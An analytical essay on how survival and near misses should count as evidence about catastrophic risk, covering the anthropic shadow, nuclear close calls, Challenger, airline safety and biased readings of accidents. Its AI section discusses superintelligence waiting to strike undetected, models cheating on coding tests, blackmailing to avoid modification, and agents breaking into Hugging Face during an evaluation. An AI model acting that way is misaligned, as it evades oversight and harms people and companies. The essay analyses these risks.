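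*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to challenge one possible defence of the anthropic shadow, the claim that our own existence should never surprise us. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, and survives the first round. If survival were not evidence about the gun, the player would have no reason to keep the same one for the second round. But a player who plans from the start to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about one chance in 1,000, because switching guarantees using the dangerous gun once. One reader defended the anthropic shadow in the comments but later withdrew the defence.

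A better defence relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, a rule for reasoning as if you were a random member of some group of observers. What you can learn from surviving depends on which group you choose. Suppose there are 100 planets, each with the same number of people before its cold war and, if it survives, the same number again afterwards. Cold wars destroy either 99 of the planets or only 10. If the group is everyone who ever lives on these planets, your chance of living after a cold war is about 1 per cent in the deadly case and about 47 per cent in the mild one, so finding yourself there is strong evidence that cold wars are mild. If the group is only the people who live after a cold war, the chance is 100 per cent in both cases and you learn nothing.

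This example comes from the discussion under Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* (2023). Taylor argues that the self-sampling assumption and its main rival, which favours worlds with more observers, both normally treat survival as evidence. Taylor also calls the restricted group an odd choice. *Against Anthropic Shadow* adds that outside toy examples it isn't clear how to define the group, since it would have to include aliens at the "same" point in their history as us.

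Christopher King (2023), in *Anthropically Blind*, objects that anyone who could plan ahead would decide not to use the shadow. In his example, a coin either always lands on zero or is fair, with equal probability, and the player dies the first time it lands on one. Before each toss the player forecasts the chance of a one, and a friend receives a reward for the forecast's accuracy, even if the player dies. After seven zeros, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a one on the next toss at 1 in 258. A player who used the shadow, and so believed that survival had taught them nothing, would still say 25 per cent. But a player who wanted to help the friend would plan, before the game started, to forecast 1 in 258 after seven zeros.

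I find these objections convincing as a group, because the anthropic shadow argument depends on a special choice of observers that nobody has justified for the real world.

Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow may not need to change their risk estimates much. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the supposed bias by using the Earth's relatively late formation to limit how often planets are destroyed, since if destruction were frequent, we would more likely live on a planet that formed earlier. Thomas reports their result as an average of at least 2.5 billion years between such events, at 95 per cent confidence. Ordinary reasoning from survival gives at least 4.5 billion years.

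### How much of the record is missing

According to Ćirković and colleagues' formula, the shadow would matter most for disasters that usually kill everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which contains an earlier version of the model, mentions the Toba eruption of about 74,000 years ago. According to one speculative hypothesis, the eruption reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. If eruptions like that usually kill everyone, most worlds that had one have nobody left to study it.

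Partial disasters are different because they leave nearly everyone alive. If the probability P of such an event is 0.5 and humanity survives 999 in 1,000 of them, survivors find the event in 49.97 per cent of their histories instead of 50 per cent. The Three Mile Island accident could not have wiped out the people who would later count reactor accidents. This effect therefore removes almost nothing from the record of how *often* a technology fails.

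The record of how far accidents go is different, because survivors will always find that no accident has killed everyone. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of accidents with the Dangerous technology become catastrophes, compared with 1 per cent for the Resilient one. If catastrophe means extinction, then after 20 years with ten stopped accidents, ordinary reasoning favours Resilient over Dangerous by about 8 to 1. Someone who takes survival for granted gets only about 1.1 to 1. The shadow would thus remove nearly all the reassurance from containment while leaving the evidence about frequency almost intact.

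Someone who accepted the shadow would also have to treat a year without an accident as weak evidence for Dangerous over Resilient, which is strange because both have accidents equally often. Extinction removes some of the Dangerous worlds that had accidents, so quiet years are slightly more common among surviving Dangerous worlds than among surviving Resilient ones.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the anthropic shadow to predictions of doom, arguing that a long list of failed prophecies should not reassure us because nobody would be here if an earlier prophet had been right. A later note on the essay suggests that this argument may be "too clever". If Thomas is right, the list is some evidence that such prophets are unreliable, though how much depends on whether the new forecast resembles the old ones.

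### Nuclear close calls

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some people conclude that deterrence is safe, and others that the world has been lucky. If the chance of nuclear war were 5 per cent every year, the probability of 80 years without one would be only 1.7 per cent. It would be 45 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 92 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The record since 1945 is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about 2 to 1.

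The shadow hardly affects this conclusion, because many possible nuclear wars would leave survivors. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 5 per cent a year, and one such war in ten would kill everyone. The probability of 80 years without a nuclear war is then 1.7 per cent, or 2.5 per cent if we take survival for granted. King also thinks people can treat survival of the Cold War as ordinary evidence. He concedes that his argument about planning ahead does not strictly cover it, since the events happened before he was born, but he thinks it would be unnatural to suppose the rules changed at his birth.

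Close calls can tell us more about risk than the number of years without a disaster. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Because people survive events like this one, no selection effect hides them from us, though many are kept secret.

A reader's comment on *Anthropically Blind* shows how such incidents can reveal a danger that survival alone would not. Suppose you die only if two coins both land on one, and you don't know whether either coin can land that way. After many tosses, you have seen each coin land on one, but never both together. If both coins are fair, your chance of dying on the next toss is one in four, even though you have survived every toss so far. King replies that this has nothing to do with death, since you would reason the same way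 if two ones won you a diamond. King is right, and the example is useful because it doesn't depend on death. If each safeguard against nuclear war has failed at some point, people can worry about all of them failing together without any theory about observers.

Martin Hellman, an engineer, used incidents in this way in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He estimated the risk from one path to war, a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year, and one of the three did. He then put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10 and 50 per cent, and the chance that this leads to full-scale war at between 10 and 50 per cent as well. The product is

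0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005 a year

The chance of such a war in 80 years is about 1.6 per cent at the low end and about 33 per cent at the high end. The world's survival was likely under either figure, so it favours the lower one by only about 1.5 to 1.

In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett described 14 paths to nuclear war, including false alarms and the escalation of conventional wars, and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to such a war. An analyst can use the incidents to estimate how often each path begins, but must then estimate the chance of each later step. The dataset was a start on these estimates and did not yield a total probability.

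The main objection to such estimates is that only the early factors come from the historical record, and the later ones are matters of judgement. No crisis since 1945 has led to the use of a nuclear weapon, so Hellman had no past cases from which to calculate how often one does. His two ranges account for the whole 25-fold spread in his answer. The list of incidents is also uncertain, because governments keep some secret and analysts disagree about which of the others were close calls. Even if Petrov had passed on the warning, his superiors might have doubted it. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that closer study of many apparent near misses might reveal more safeguards than the public accounts mention, or show that officers under extreme pressure commonly behave as Petrov did. If so, the apparent run of luck would partly be evidence of safety.

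The record doesn't prove either slogan about deterrence. The yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war has probably not been as high as 5 per cent, but a risk of 0.5 per cent would be compatible with everything that has happened. At that rate, a child born today would still have about a one-in-three chance of seeing such a war in their lifetime.

### Machines that would not fail visibly first

The second argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last moment. They conclude that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Unlike the first argument, this one does not depend on who survives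 to keep records.

This requires a premise about the capable system, which is that it would recognize when an attempt was likely to fail and would wait. The premise is plausible for a system that knows its own strength. But a system that overestimated its chances would act too early and might get caught. If 20 systems were strong enough to try but too weak to succeed, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this, the chance of at least one visible attempt would be 88 per cent. With two such systems it would be only 19 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, which would lower the first figure.)

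The argument therefore also depends on few systems falling between harmless and unstoppable, as Kokotajlo suggested in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy. They don't expect an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence to destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. The analogy shows that effects need not grow in proportion to ability, but it doesn't rule out intermediate stages, since humans built aeroplanes and orbited the Earth before they reached the Moon.

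People who expect gradual failure emphasize these intermediate stages. Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI system, someone will probably have built a slightly less powerful one. If systems improve in small steps and many people use each version, their failures should grow gradually too. Kokotajlo's critic, who expected plenty of visible failures first, made the same kind of prediction. But a system's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities improve steadily, because it could act only once after waiting and improving for years.

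Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers may learn little from small AI failures, even if failures grow gradually. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They understood the spacecraft well enough to fix it, and 15 of the next 16 missions succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. They may therefore suppress a small failure without removing its cause. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it concerns current engineering practice, which researchers can check. It also implies that developers would learn much more from small failures if they could trace the causes.

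By August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could cite systems that cheated on coding problems and, in laboratory tests, tried blackmail to avoid modification. They noted that people dismissed AI escape attempts as rare and contrived. Dismissing them became harder in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, as the testing organization METR reported in August. The attack counts heavily against the old assumption that no meaningful public failure would precede a catastrophe. It also shows that AI systems can do harm and still be stopped, since these agents harmed a real company before people stopped them.

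The Hugging Face attack does much less to settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky and Soares, because both sides expected weaker systems to fail visibly. If such an attack had a probability of 90 per cent on one view and 70 per cent on the other, it would favour the first by only about 1.3 to 1. A series of larger failures, each by a more capable system and each harder to stop, would be stronger evidence for gradual failure. The attack does count against a smaller prediction by Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote that when AI systems try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". The press covered the attack widely.

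If the discontinuity argument is right, the absence of a large AI disaster is poor evidence of safety, and so is the containment of small ones. But discontinuity alone does not make a catastrophe more likely. Someone who wants to show that superintelligence would kill everyone still needs separate reasons to think it would have both the motive and the ability.

### Whether such a theory is unfalsifiable

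A sceptic may complain that nothing could count against a theory like this. If AI systems misbehave, its supporters say the danger is real, and if the systems behave well, its supporters say a clever system would hide its intentions. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations.

The complaint is fair against anyone who counts both outcomes as support, which is the mistake Earl Warren made about sabotage. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the misbehaviour of current systems as a warning sign, so to be consistent, they must accept that they would have had less reason to worry if AI systems had become steadily more capable without ever cheating or deceiving anyone.

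Someone who says that neither a contained accident nor its absence matters doesn't make this mistake. If a contained accident has a probability of 90 per cent whether or not superintelligence would be fatal, both the accident and its absence have a likelihood ratio of 1. Neither is then evidence for or against the theory that superintelligence would be fatal, so a supporter of the theory can't use the next contained accident as an argument for it.

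If a superintelligence built with present methods had every opportunity to take over and left people unharmed for decades, that would refute the theory's claim that any such system would kill everyone. But people could observe this only after taking the risk. The theory's supporting claims are easier to test beforehand. Researchers can study whether more capable systems hide their failures better, and whether developers can trace a failure to its cause as the Apollo engineers did.

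The anthropic shadow is harder to test in this way because it is a rule for interpreting evidence, and no run of accidents would show that it is right. King says that no number of strange escapes would persuade him that it is. A long enough series would make him suspect that something was protecting the world, which would be a reason to expect more escapes. He would reconsider if people who applied the shadow to personal risks such as car crashes consistently made better decisions than people who did not, provided there was no simpler explanation.

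## Why near misses reassure people

People often give survival a lot of weight, whether or not they should. After hearing that a storm turned away or that a damaged spacecraft finished its mission, many take more risks than if they had heard nothing. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and several colleagues have studied this reaction in a series of experiments. Dillon's *Close encounters* defines a near miss as an event in which a person has a real expectation of disaster but escapes it by chance. This definition is narrower than the sense used so far, because it excludes accidents that a planned safeguard stopped.

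### Two readings of one event

Suppose a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. One resident remembers it as a disaster that did not occur and concludes that the city copes well with hurricanes, while another remembers it as a disaster that almost happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguish these two readings in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. Dillon calls the first a *resilient* near miss and the second a *vulnerable* one.

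Sandman (2014), who advises organizations on how to talk about risk, credits good work for preventing the accident in a resilient near miss and luck in a vulnerable one. He adds that these are mostly ways of seeing a near miss rather than separate kinds of event. People interpreted Three Mile Island, one of the first crises he worked on, in at least three ways. The public saw a serious accident. The nuclear industry saw a false alarm, because nobody died despite the many errors at the plant. Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss.

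### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias* is judging how risky or wise a decision was by how it turned out. To test for it, an experimenter describes the same decision to several groups but gives each group a different result that differs only by chance. If participants know everything the decision-maker knew, the groups should give the same ratings.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager whose mission failed. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that organizations lose a chance to learn when they don't hold managers accountable for near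 misses.

Careless managers fail more often, so a mission's result is some evidence about its manager, but this doesn't justify the participants' grouping of near misses with successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless manager's missions run into serious trouble 40 per cent of the time and a careful manager's 10 per cent, and that once there is trouble, luck alone decides whether the mission fails. A near miss is then four times as probable under a careless manager as under a careful one, and so is a failure. An evaluator who began with even odds should be 80 per cent confident that the manager is careless after either result, and only 40 per cent confident after a trouble-free success. A near miss should therefore lower the evaluator's opinion of the manager exactly as much as a failure does.

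The experiment can't show whether people rate lucky managers too generously or unlucky ones too harshly. If the evaluators already knew exactly how risky the decisions were, all three managers deserved the same rating, and the evaluators' mistake was to blame the unlucky one.

Pilots show a similar pattern. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes research in which the outcome of a flight influenced pilots' opinion of the decisions made on it. They interpreted events that led to a close call much like events that ended well. Flying experience therefore didn't protect them from the bias, just as working for NASA didn't protect the evaluators in the earlier experiment.

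### What changes after a harmless escape

Dillon and Tinsley tested people's decisions as well as their ratings of managers. In one computer exercise, participants entered a vehicle's operations day by day and could consult estimates of damage to its wheels. All of them saw the same data on failures, but one group's screen left out the last paragraph, which described near misses. Participants who read that paragraph were more likely to choose the riskier option.

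The researchers distinguish three things that could change after a near miss: the probability of failure a person would state if asked, the *perceived risk* (how dangerous the situation feels), and the choice the person makes. In the 2008 experiments, perceived risk fell and choices became riskier, but people had not necessarily lowered their stated probability. Dillon and Tinsley suggest the feeling comes from quick association and the probability from following rules, so one can change without the other. In a slightly different later account, Dillon thinks near misses change how people perceive an event's danger or consequences, through their memories, but leave their assessment of its likelihood much the same.

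If people took more risks after a near miss because they had concluded that failure was less likely, their stated probabilities of failure should have fallen too. Someone who gives the same probability as before but takes a bigger gamble can't use Bayes' rule to justify it, unless the near miss also gave them good reason to expect less damage from a failure.

The effect also appears with natural hazards. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people with information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively. The 2012 experiments extended the finding to three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate before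 a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. In all three, people who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions. Recognizing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted the effect.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley compared people who knew of a near miss without harm, people who knew of one with conspicuous harm (a "vulnerable" near miss), and people who knew of none. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. According to Sandman's summary of the research, hearing about a vulnerable near miss leaves people roughly as careful as hearing about none. Conspicuous harm therefore seems to cancel the reassurance without making people more careful than they were to begin with, which matters to anyone hoping that near misses will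 serve as warnings.

The 2015 experiment also suggests that optimism partly explains why near misses reassure people. Participants who read about a near miss that left no obvious signs of damage felt more optimistic and did less to protect themselves than those who read about other kinds. General willingness to take risks was the same in every group.

The same few researchers ran most of these experiments, and evidence from outside their group is more mixed. Dillon mentions a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The needless evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. In Florida, other researchers surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas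 while Hurricane Dorian threatened them, and questioned 255 of the households again after it did not make landfall there. Worry about flooding had decreased, but some decrease is to be expected once a storm has gone.

*Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, found a statistically significant association between close calls and higher perceived risk. Of the 106 students who had had a close call on a farm in the past year, between 78 and 91 per cent reported a high perception of risk, depending on the hazard. Students with the most dangerous jobs may have more close calls and rightly see more danger. A survey can't separate that from an effect of the close call itself. But a close call with a bull is also much harder to remember as something that didn't happen than a storm you only read about.

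The evidence suggests that people respond largely to how much harm they can see or vividly imagine, which is a poor guide to how close an event came to something much worse. The false missile alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983 damaged nothing, so by this standard it should have been reassuring, although few accidents could have led more directly to a global catastrophe.

### When reassurance is reasonable

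It would be wrong to treat all reassurance as bias. Sandman explains the exception by asking whether people already know how often a dangerous event ends in an accident. Suppose a newcomer at a chemical plant has no idea what share of mishaps with a tank end in an explosion, and treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n mishaps without an explosion, the newcomer should put the chance that the next mishap ends in one at 1/(n + 2). The safety manager has records of 1,000 earlier mishaps, 10 of which ended in explosions, and adds the new ones to that total. (The plant is invented.)

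| Harmless mishaps since then | Newcomer's estimate | Safety manager's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 33% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.91% |

The newcomer is right to be reassured, and after 100 harmless mishaps has roughly the estimate that the manager started with. The manager has learned almost nothing about how often mishaps end in explosions, but may learn something about how often mishaps happen. If mishaps increase from 10 to 20 a year, the manager should expect an explosion about every five years instead of every ten. But if the manager reports those 20 mishaps as a warning, workers may be reassured, because they hear about 20 more occasions when the tank did not explode. As Sandman says, both reactions can be rational.

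The table also shows that after one harmless mishap, the newcomer should still see a one-in-three chance that the next one will end in an explosion, so one escape is far too little evidence for feeling safe.

Reassurance is also an error when the outcome adds nothing to what people already know about the risk. Dillon says that people given the same costs and calculated risks still evaluate them differently depending on their own near misses. If the stated risk already accounts for the earlier storms, someone who lowers it because one of them missed is counting the same evidence twice.

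Evidence from one hazard may not apply to the next. Sandman gives the example of infection control in hospitals, where every nurse has at some time broken the rules without anyone becoming infected, and many conclude that the rules leave room for error. That may be correct for common infections, but the earlier lapses were a bad guide to the risk from a germ like Ebola, which two nurses in Dallas caught from a patient in 2014.

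It is sometimes hard to tell whether people are wrong to be reassured by a near miss. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness*, a recent paper on winter storms, describes research on aftershock warnings after the Loma Prieta earthquake in California. Residents whose homes had escaped substantial damage tended to conclude that later threats would be limited too, which the paper calls normalization bias. But a house that has withstood a large earthquake will usually withstand a smaller aftershock. If the residents made a mistake, it was to assume their homes would also withstand shocks as large as the first, or to overlook hidden damage.

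Near misses can also alarm people mistakenly. Sandman warns safety professionals against the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of near misses means an accident is overdue. If a tank has a 1 per cent chance of exploding in each mishap, that chance does not rise because the last 50 mishaps caused no explosion.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In the experiments, one person reads about one or two near misses. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an organization that had many of them, NASA, where O-ring seals burned on shuttle flights before the loss of *Challenger*. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes what she calls the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organization gradually come to treat departures from its own safety standards as normal. She rejects the usual story that managers knowingly broke the rules.

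In Vaughan's account, the process ran in a cycle. Engineers noticed a sign of possible danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew again. At the next review, they compared the new damage with what they had accepted last time, not with the original standard. The acceptable condition of the joint therefore moved from conservative in 1977 to very risky in 1986, although nobody had decided on so large a change.

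This can happen quickly. Suppose engineers accept any burn up to 10 per cent deeper than the deepest one that has already flown safely. After ten rounds, they could be accepting burns 2.6 times as deep as the first. Each decision would look cautious because the shuttle had just returned from a flight with nearly the same damage.

The engineers added heat-resistant putty as a further sealant, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that these fixes seemed to work, because the shuttle kept returning. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, insists that nobody was playing Russian roulette and that analysis of the damage and the success of later missions had convinced people it was safe to fly. She calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

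The successful missions deserved less weight than they received. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger* was lost. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 24 safe returns would still have been 38 per cent. That record favours a risk of 1 in 100,000 over a risk of 1 in 25 by less than 3 to 1. It was an even weaker guide to *Challenger*'s final flight, because engineers had warned about the low temperatures forecast for the launch, although they lacked enough data to persuade the managers.

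Vaughan's case has its own weakness because she began with an accident and worked backwards. Sandman observes that investigators nearly always find earlier near misses after a serious accident, while nobody catalogues the near misses that led to nothing. Vaughan partly concedes this in a later essay, *System Effects*. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle that NASA treated as operational, and many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Among so many anomalies, neither the burned seals nor the foam debris involved in the 2003 loss of the shuttle *Columbia* stood out as a danger signal. Her account is therefore good evidence about how an organization can lose sight of a real warning, but we can't use it to estimate what share of the anomalies that organizations learn to live with are dangerous.

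### Which near misses airlines learned from

Research on airlines avoids part of this problem because it includes near misses that no accident followed. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley asked whether American commercial airlines could keep improving when accidents had become so rare. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved their safety after their own and other airlines' accidents, but near misses led to changes only when there were obvious signs of a major risk.

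Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines were attentive to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They did not look closely at the kinds of near miss that had not yet caused an accident, such as an aeroplane rolling on the runway when it should be stopped. Madsen said that airlines are more attentive to near misses than any other industry in the world, but that apparently benign ones "might be slipping through the cracks."

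Ignoring some events may have been sensible. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which Georgetown University quotes in its account of the study, covers any occurrence, other than an accident, that affected or could have affected the safe operation of an aircraft. Many such events are surely harmless, and an airline can't investigate them all equally. Whether an event resembles a past accident also depends on how one describes it. An aircraft rolling when it should be stopped could be described as a minor error or as a possible cause of a runway collision, like the deadliest accident in aviation.

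Madsen and colleagues recommend, among other things, that airlines re-examine events the industry once considered unacceptable but that have since become common. This would directly check for the drift that Vaughan found at NASA.

The airline result is discouraging for existential risk. Airlines learned from near misses that resembled earlier accidents, but humans have never gone extinct, so no near miss can resemble an earlier extinction. If other organizations learn the same way, they will take a laboratory infection seriously as a danger to staff, because staff have died before, but give it less weight as evidence about a pandemic nobody would survive.

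### What the wording of an accident report can change

An investigator could truthfully report that the quarantine worked in the laboratory accident and nobody else caught the virus, or that the cabinet and the mask both failed, leaving only the quarantine rule to protect the public. The experiments suggest that readers of the first report would become less careful than people who had never heard of the accident. Readers of the second would probably be about as careful as before, although the technician's death might make some of them more alarmed. None of these experiments involved AI, so people may not react the same way to reports about the attack on Hugging Face.

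Sandman advises people who want a near miss to work as a warning to emphasize luck and play down how well everyone coped, but first to show, if it is true, that a known share of such events end in accidents. This advice suits a safety manager whose records can show this. Without such records, a writer who leaves out the safeguards that worked is hiding evidence readers need, and so is a company that leaves out the role of luck.

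An investigator can often find out whether luck or a safeguard stopped an accident. If the technician went into isolation because the rule required it and someone enforced it, the quarantine stopped the accident. If the technician was still at work when a colleague noticed the broken tube, but only because a bus was late, luck kept the virus in the building. When a report records this, along with how many safeguards remained and how often each has failed before, readers' judgments depend much less on how the report is worded.

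An investigator can meet Sandman's condition for tanks and aircraft, but not for extinction, which has no past cases to count. Even an excellent report therefore can't establish how often such an accident would end in extinction, and readers are likely to guess based on what they already thought of the technology.

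## How supporters and opponents read the same accident

When people with opposite opinions receive the same mixed evidence, each side often reads it as support for what it already believes. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1979 with 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so neither result was always paired with the better method. Students on both sides still found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and afterwards they reported holding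 their original views more strongly.

People also judge studies unevenly in other disputes. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* describes an experiment in which 662 people read one study that found harm from violent video games and one that found none. The 397 who already believed the games were harmful rated the first study's quality 4.7 on average and the second's 3.2. The 265 sceptics rated them 3.4 and 4.2. Both groups favoured the study they agreed with, but the believers' preference was nearly twice as large.

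### Identical accounts of a contained breakdown

In three studies reported in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, Plous (1991) had supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked and judged a catastrophe less likely than before, while opponents focused on the breakdown having happened at all and judged a catastrophe more likely.

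The students who read about capital punishment could accept one study and find fault with the other, but Plous's readers were judging a single event that included both the failure and its containment. Supporters and opponents could both accept the whole account and still become more confident in their views. Everyone read the same text, so wording can't explain why the two groups reacted differently, whereas in the near-miss experiments different descriptions led people to take different precautions.

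Plous's paper is subtitled "Do Accidents Make Us Safer?" An accident can make a technology safer by exposing weaknesses that engineers can then repair. But the people who run a technology usually support it. If they react as the supporters in Plous's study did, a contained accident will make them more confident in the existing safeguards and perhaps less willing to pay for better ones.

### Reported and measured changes of mind

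People who say their opinion has hardened may be wrong. Someone who has just spent ten minutes finding fault with an unwelcome study of capital punishment may feel surer than before, even though they would have given the same answer on the issue that morning. In 1993, Arthur Miller, John McHoskey and colleagues checked this by comparing people's attitudes before and after they read mixed evidence. Participants preferred the evidence that agreed with them, but comparing their attitudes directly did not show the general polarization that people's own reports had suggested.

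A Dutch survey found a similar mismatch outside the laboratory. *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* reports surveys of the same sample of citizens two months before the accident and one, six and nineteen months after it. People's own estimates of how much their attitudes had changed were only weakly related to how much their answers had changed.

The answers also depended on when people were asked. Attitudes to nuclear energy were more hostile one month after Chernobyl, had softened five months later, and were more hostile than ever by the end of 1987. A researcher who stopped after six months would have concluded that the accident's effect was wearing off.

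These findings cast more doubt on polarization than on biased assimilation. There is good evidence that people judge welcome and unwelcome evidence by different standards, but much less evidence that seeing mixed evidence once leaves them lastingly further apart. Plous's experiments are therefore stronger evidence about how people interpret an accident than about what they will believe a year later.

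### What two careful readers would conclude

Plous's readers moved further apart, unlike the supporter and opponent in the earlier example of a hypothetical technology, who used Bayes' rule and moved closer together after a stopped accident.

The numbers in that example can also produce Plous's result, without either person accepting a false statement, if each considers only one of the two facts they read. Suppose the supporter considers only that the accident stopped. Once an accident has begun, the chance that it stops is 80 per cent if the technology is Dangerous and 99 per cent otherwise, so his estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe falls from 0.66 to 0.57 per cent. The opponent considers only that an accident happened, so her estimate rises from 6.18 to 6.47 per cent.

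This does not prove that Plous's participants made that mistake. If supporters had the "fault-tolerant" worldview that Jern and colleagues described, they already expected breakdowns and would have learned more from the containment. Opponents with the "fault-free" worldview would have learned more from the breakdown. Both groups would then have had good reason to concentrate on different facts, so we can't tell from their attention alone whether they were reasoning badly.

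Both groups are reasoning well only if they held these views before the accident. A supporter who used to promise that the plant would not break down can't reasonably decide that breakdowns are inevitable on the day one happens, and then count the containment as good news. An opponent who always said that breakdowns were common has the same problem, since one more should hardly surprise her. Each side must also have considered the fact that the other side emphasizes and found it less important.

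### After Chernobyl and Fukushima

Supporters had a harder case to make after real disasters than after reading Plous's accounts. Safeguards did not prevent large releases of radiation at Chernobyl in 1986 or Fukushima in 2011, so supporters could not simply point to the safeguards that had worked.

Jones, Elgueta and Eiser (2015), in *Reconciling nuclear risk*, describe a study by Eiser, Spears and Webley (1989) of people living near a British nuclear power station. Residents' attitudes to nuclear power became more negative after Chernobyl, but the change was fairly small. Those with more favourable attitudes were less likely to see the accident as a catastrophe. *Nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl* similarly reports that, among 840 people at universities in five countries, reactions to the accident were closely related to views on other nuclear issues. They answered the questionnaire in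 the month after the accident, so some may have formed those views because the news had frightened them.

Eiser and his co-workers later compared supporters' responses with the psychologist Robert Abelson's 1959 description of four ways to deal with an uncomfortable fact. Supporters could dismiss Chernobyl as a rare event (denial) or say that it had little relevance to Britain (differentiation). They could also emphasize the benefits of nuclear power (bolstering) or say that the accident would improve the industry in the long run, for example through stricter regulation (transcendence). Some of these responses may be correct. The Chernobyl reactor lacked the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors, which is a good reason to expect a different outcome from a similar failure elsewhere.

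Jones and colleagues tested which of these responses mattered most after Fukushima. About a month after the accident, they recruited 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield for an online exercise. Participants had to supply all of Britain's electricity from coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports, with no more than half from any one source. Unlike an ordinary opinion poll, the exercise made participants who rejected nuclear power choose an alternative.

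The average share given to nuclear power did not differ significantly from the share another sample had chosen a year before the accident, and both were between 21 and 24 per cent. Supporters of nuclear power gave it 36.5 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent among everyone else. Even so, supporters on average agreed slightly that Fukushima had led them to rely less on nuclear power.

The researchers then looked for beliefs that predicted the nuclear share after accounting for general support. The beliefs that Britain needed nuclear power and that it made the energy supply more secure both predicted a larger share. People who claimed to know more about electricity generation also chose a larger share. Beliefs about the risk of another disaster did not predict the share once the researchers had accounted for the other factors. Jones and colleagues conclude that supporters kept their position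 mainly by emphasizing how necessary nuclear power was.

This fits the data, but the study can't show that supporters adopted the argument because of Fukushima. They may have believed for years that Britain needed nuclear power. The study would also have counted anyone the accident had turned against nuclear power as a non-supporter, so the supporters were by definition people whose support had survived. And people can accept a technology's risk because they think the technology is necessary, without thinking the risk is small. A supporter could become more worried about accidents after Fukushima and still, without any bias, choose the same amount of nuclear power.

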